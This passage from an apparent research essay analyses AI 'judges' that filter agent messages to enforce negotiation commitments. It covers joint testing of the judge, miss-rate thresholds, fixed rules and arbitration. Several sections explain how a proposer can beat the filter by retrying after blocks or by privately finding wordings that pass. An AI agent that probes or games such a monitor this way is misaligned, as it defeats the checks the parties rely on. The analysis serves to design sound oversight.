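Narrow questions recover some of the lost accuracy, as in SCOPE, where the parties could also trace a bad verdict to one wrong answer. Mazza and Levi use a strong model instead of a sound solver to check their programs. They acknowledge that this gives up formal guarantees in order to handle policies "no solver accepts".

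Joint testing can replace some of the missing proof. The seller writes the threats it fears, and the buyer writes the harmless messages it expects to need. Both keep their lists secret until they have frozen the judge, so nobody can tune it to pass. If the seller writes 300 threats and the judge catches them all, the seller can be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 1% of threats of that kind, because a judge with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time.

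That figure doesn't apply to messages written later by someone who can test them against a copy of the judge. The parties could therefore run the judge on a server they both trust and limit how often each may query it. DiGiovanni mentions a mutually trusted server as a way for agents to learn of each other's commitments. The seller would give up the right to inspect the weights, but it had learned little from them.

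Finally, the designer can place the judge behind fixed rules, as in Sapien, so that the judge can only tighten them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the general principle that narrowing the permitted actions preserves every earlier exclusion, provided the policy's meaning and enforcement stay the same. The seller can then read the fixed rules to learn what the filter will certainly block, and test the judge to estimate what else the filter will block.

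### How low the miss rate has to be

Whether a tested judge is good enough depends on what the other side gains by trying to get past it. The following example and its numbers are hypothetical.

An agent that would otherwise accept any deal vows to refuse one that gives it less than 40 out of 100. The deal includes warranties and delivery terms, so a judge has to decide whether an offer is worth at least 40. The proposer can offer 40 and keep 60, or offer 20. If the judge misses the violation, the agent accepts the 20 and the proposer keeps 80. If the judge blocks the acceptance, the proposer offers 40 in the next round, and the delay reduces its 60 to 60*d*.

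With a miss rate of *m*, the low offer is worth 80*m* + (1 − *m*) × 60*d* on average. That exceeds 60 when

*m* > 60(1 − *d*) / (80 − 60*d*).

If a round of delay reduces the deal's value by 5% (*d* = 0.95), trying is worthwhile once the miss rate exceeds 3/23, or 13%. If it reduces the value by 1% (*d* = 0.99), the threshold is 2.9%. Software agents may exchange offers within seconds, so a realistic *d* might be 0.999, and the threshold is then 0.3%. A judge with a 5% miss rate would make the vow credible only in the first case.

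Above the threshold, the vow fails more than occasionally, because a proposer who finds it worthwhile to try a low offer once will find it worthwhile to try again after a block. If the judge's errors are independent across attempts, one of the low offers eventually gets through. If the proposer has privately found a wording that it knows will pass, that offer gets through regardless of the judge's average miss rate.

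False blocks also weaken the vow, because they make the fair offer less valuable to the proposer. Suppose the judge wrongly blocks 20% of fair offers. This changes little if the proposer can repeat the offer with a fresh 80% chance each round. But a frozen judge may give the same offer the same verdict every time. If a false block then ends the talks, the fair offer is worth only 0.8 × 60 = 48 to the proposer, which makes a gamble on the low offer more attractive.

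| How the judge treats fair offers | Trying pays above, *d* = 0.95 | Trying pays above, *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Never blocks them | 13.0% | 2.9% |
| Blocks 20%, proposer can repeat the offer | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| Blocks 20%, and a block ends the talks | 7.0% | 1.5% |

A stricter judge can cause the vow to fail. Take *d* = 0.95 and a judge that misses 10% of violations and never blocks a fair offer. The vow holds because the miss rate is below the limit of 13%. Suppose the designer lowers the miss rate to 8%, but the judge then wrongly blocks 20% of fair offers, and each wrongful block ends the talks. The limit falls to 7%, so the proposer now does better by trying the low offer.

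A fixed rule can help the judge here. If the filter makes the agent wait after every block, and the proposer loses 20% of the deal's value each time (*d* = 0.8), the threshold rises to 37.5% when there are no false blocks. The proposer can predict the waiting time exactly, even though it cannot predict the judge. However, honest proposers also have to wait whenever the judge wrongly blocks them.

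### The two cases applied to the four clauses

Clause A needs no judge, so no opacity returns.

For clause B, fixed rules can confine the opacity to a narrow range of prices. If the parts are worth 100 to the buyer and the seller's cost is certainly between 40 and 60, the correct price limit is between 76 and 84. The filter can always allow prices up to 76, always block prices above 84, and use the learned estimate only in between. The seller can't predict the exact limit, but it can vary by only 8. In the worst case, the buyer pays 84 when the cost is 40 and keeps 27% of the gains instead of 40%.

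Clause C offers no such range, because whether a threat goes out depends only on the judge. If the parties freeze the judge and test it together, the seller gets an estimated miss rate for ordinary messages but little assurance against a buyer who searches for wordings that pass. The opacity returns almost in full unless the parties switch to a menu of fixed sentences.

Clause D would remain a problem even if everyone understood the judge perfectly, because the judge's input doesn't contain the buyer's intention. If the firm adds a probe that reads the agent's internal activity, it would have to freeze both the probe and the agent, because the next round of training can change what that activity represents.

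### Leaving meaning to an arbitrator

The parties could instead let messages through without judging their content and have an arbitrator handle complaints afterwards. The filter then only logs each message and blocks free text unless the buyer has put a deposit in escrow. If the seller complains, the arbitrator reads the record and decides whether the buyer made a threat.

An arbitrator can find out facts that were unavailable to a filter at the time, such as whether the other supplier existed and whether switching would have been worthwhile. They can also hear both sides and consider the negotiation as a whole, as labour tribunals do.

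But the ruling comes too late to stop the threat, so a penalty has to deter it. Suppose a threat would lower the price by 10, the arbitrator recognizes 80% of real threats, and the delay reduces the penalty's value by a tenth. The penalty must be more than 10 / (0.8 × 0.9), or about 13.9. A deposit of 14 is just enough if the seller complains about every threat and the buyer can gain from only one.

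Mistaken rulings cost honest buyers money. If the arbitrator upholds 5% of baseless complaints and the seller receives the 14, each one earns the seller 0.7 on average. A filing fee of 1 would make such complaints unprofitable, and a seller with a genuine complaint would still expect to recover about 11. A penalty of this size would not help a supplier that gave in to a threat and went bankrupt before the ruling.

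The parties also can't predict an arbitrator's verdict by reading code. They have to rely on past rulings, written reasons and perhaps a right of appeal. Arbitration therefore moves the opacity to a later stage, where there is more evidence and more time to correct mistakes. If the arbitrator is a language model, the parties should test it as they would have tested the judge.

Arbitration also depends on somebody having a reason to complain. Under clause C the seller has one, because the seller is the victim of a threat. But if the agent vows to refuse less than 40 and then accepts 20, it is better off than with no deal, and the proposer keeps 80 instead of 60, so neither will report the breach. An arbitrator could enforce that vow only if the filter automatically sent it every accepted deal, and if the proposer could not bribe the arbitrator to ignore a breach.
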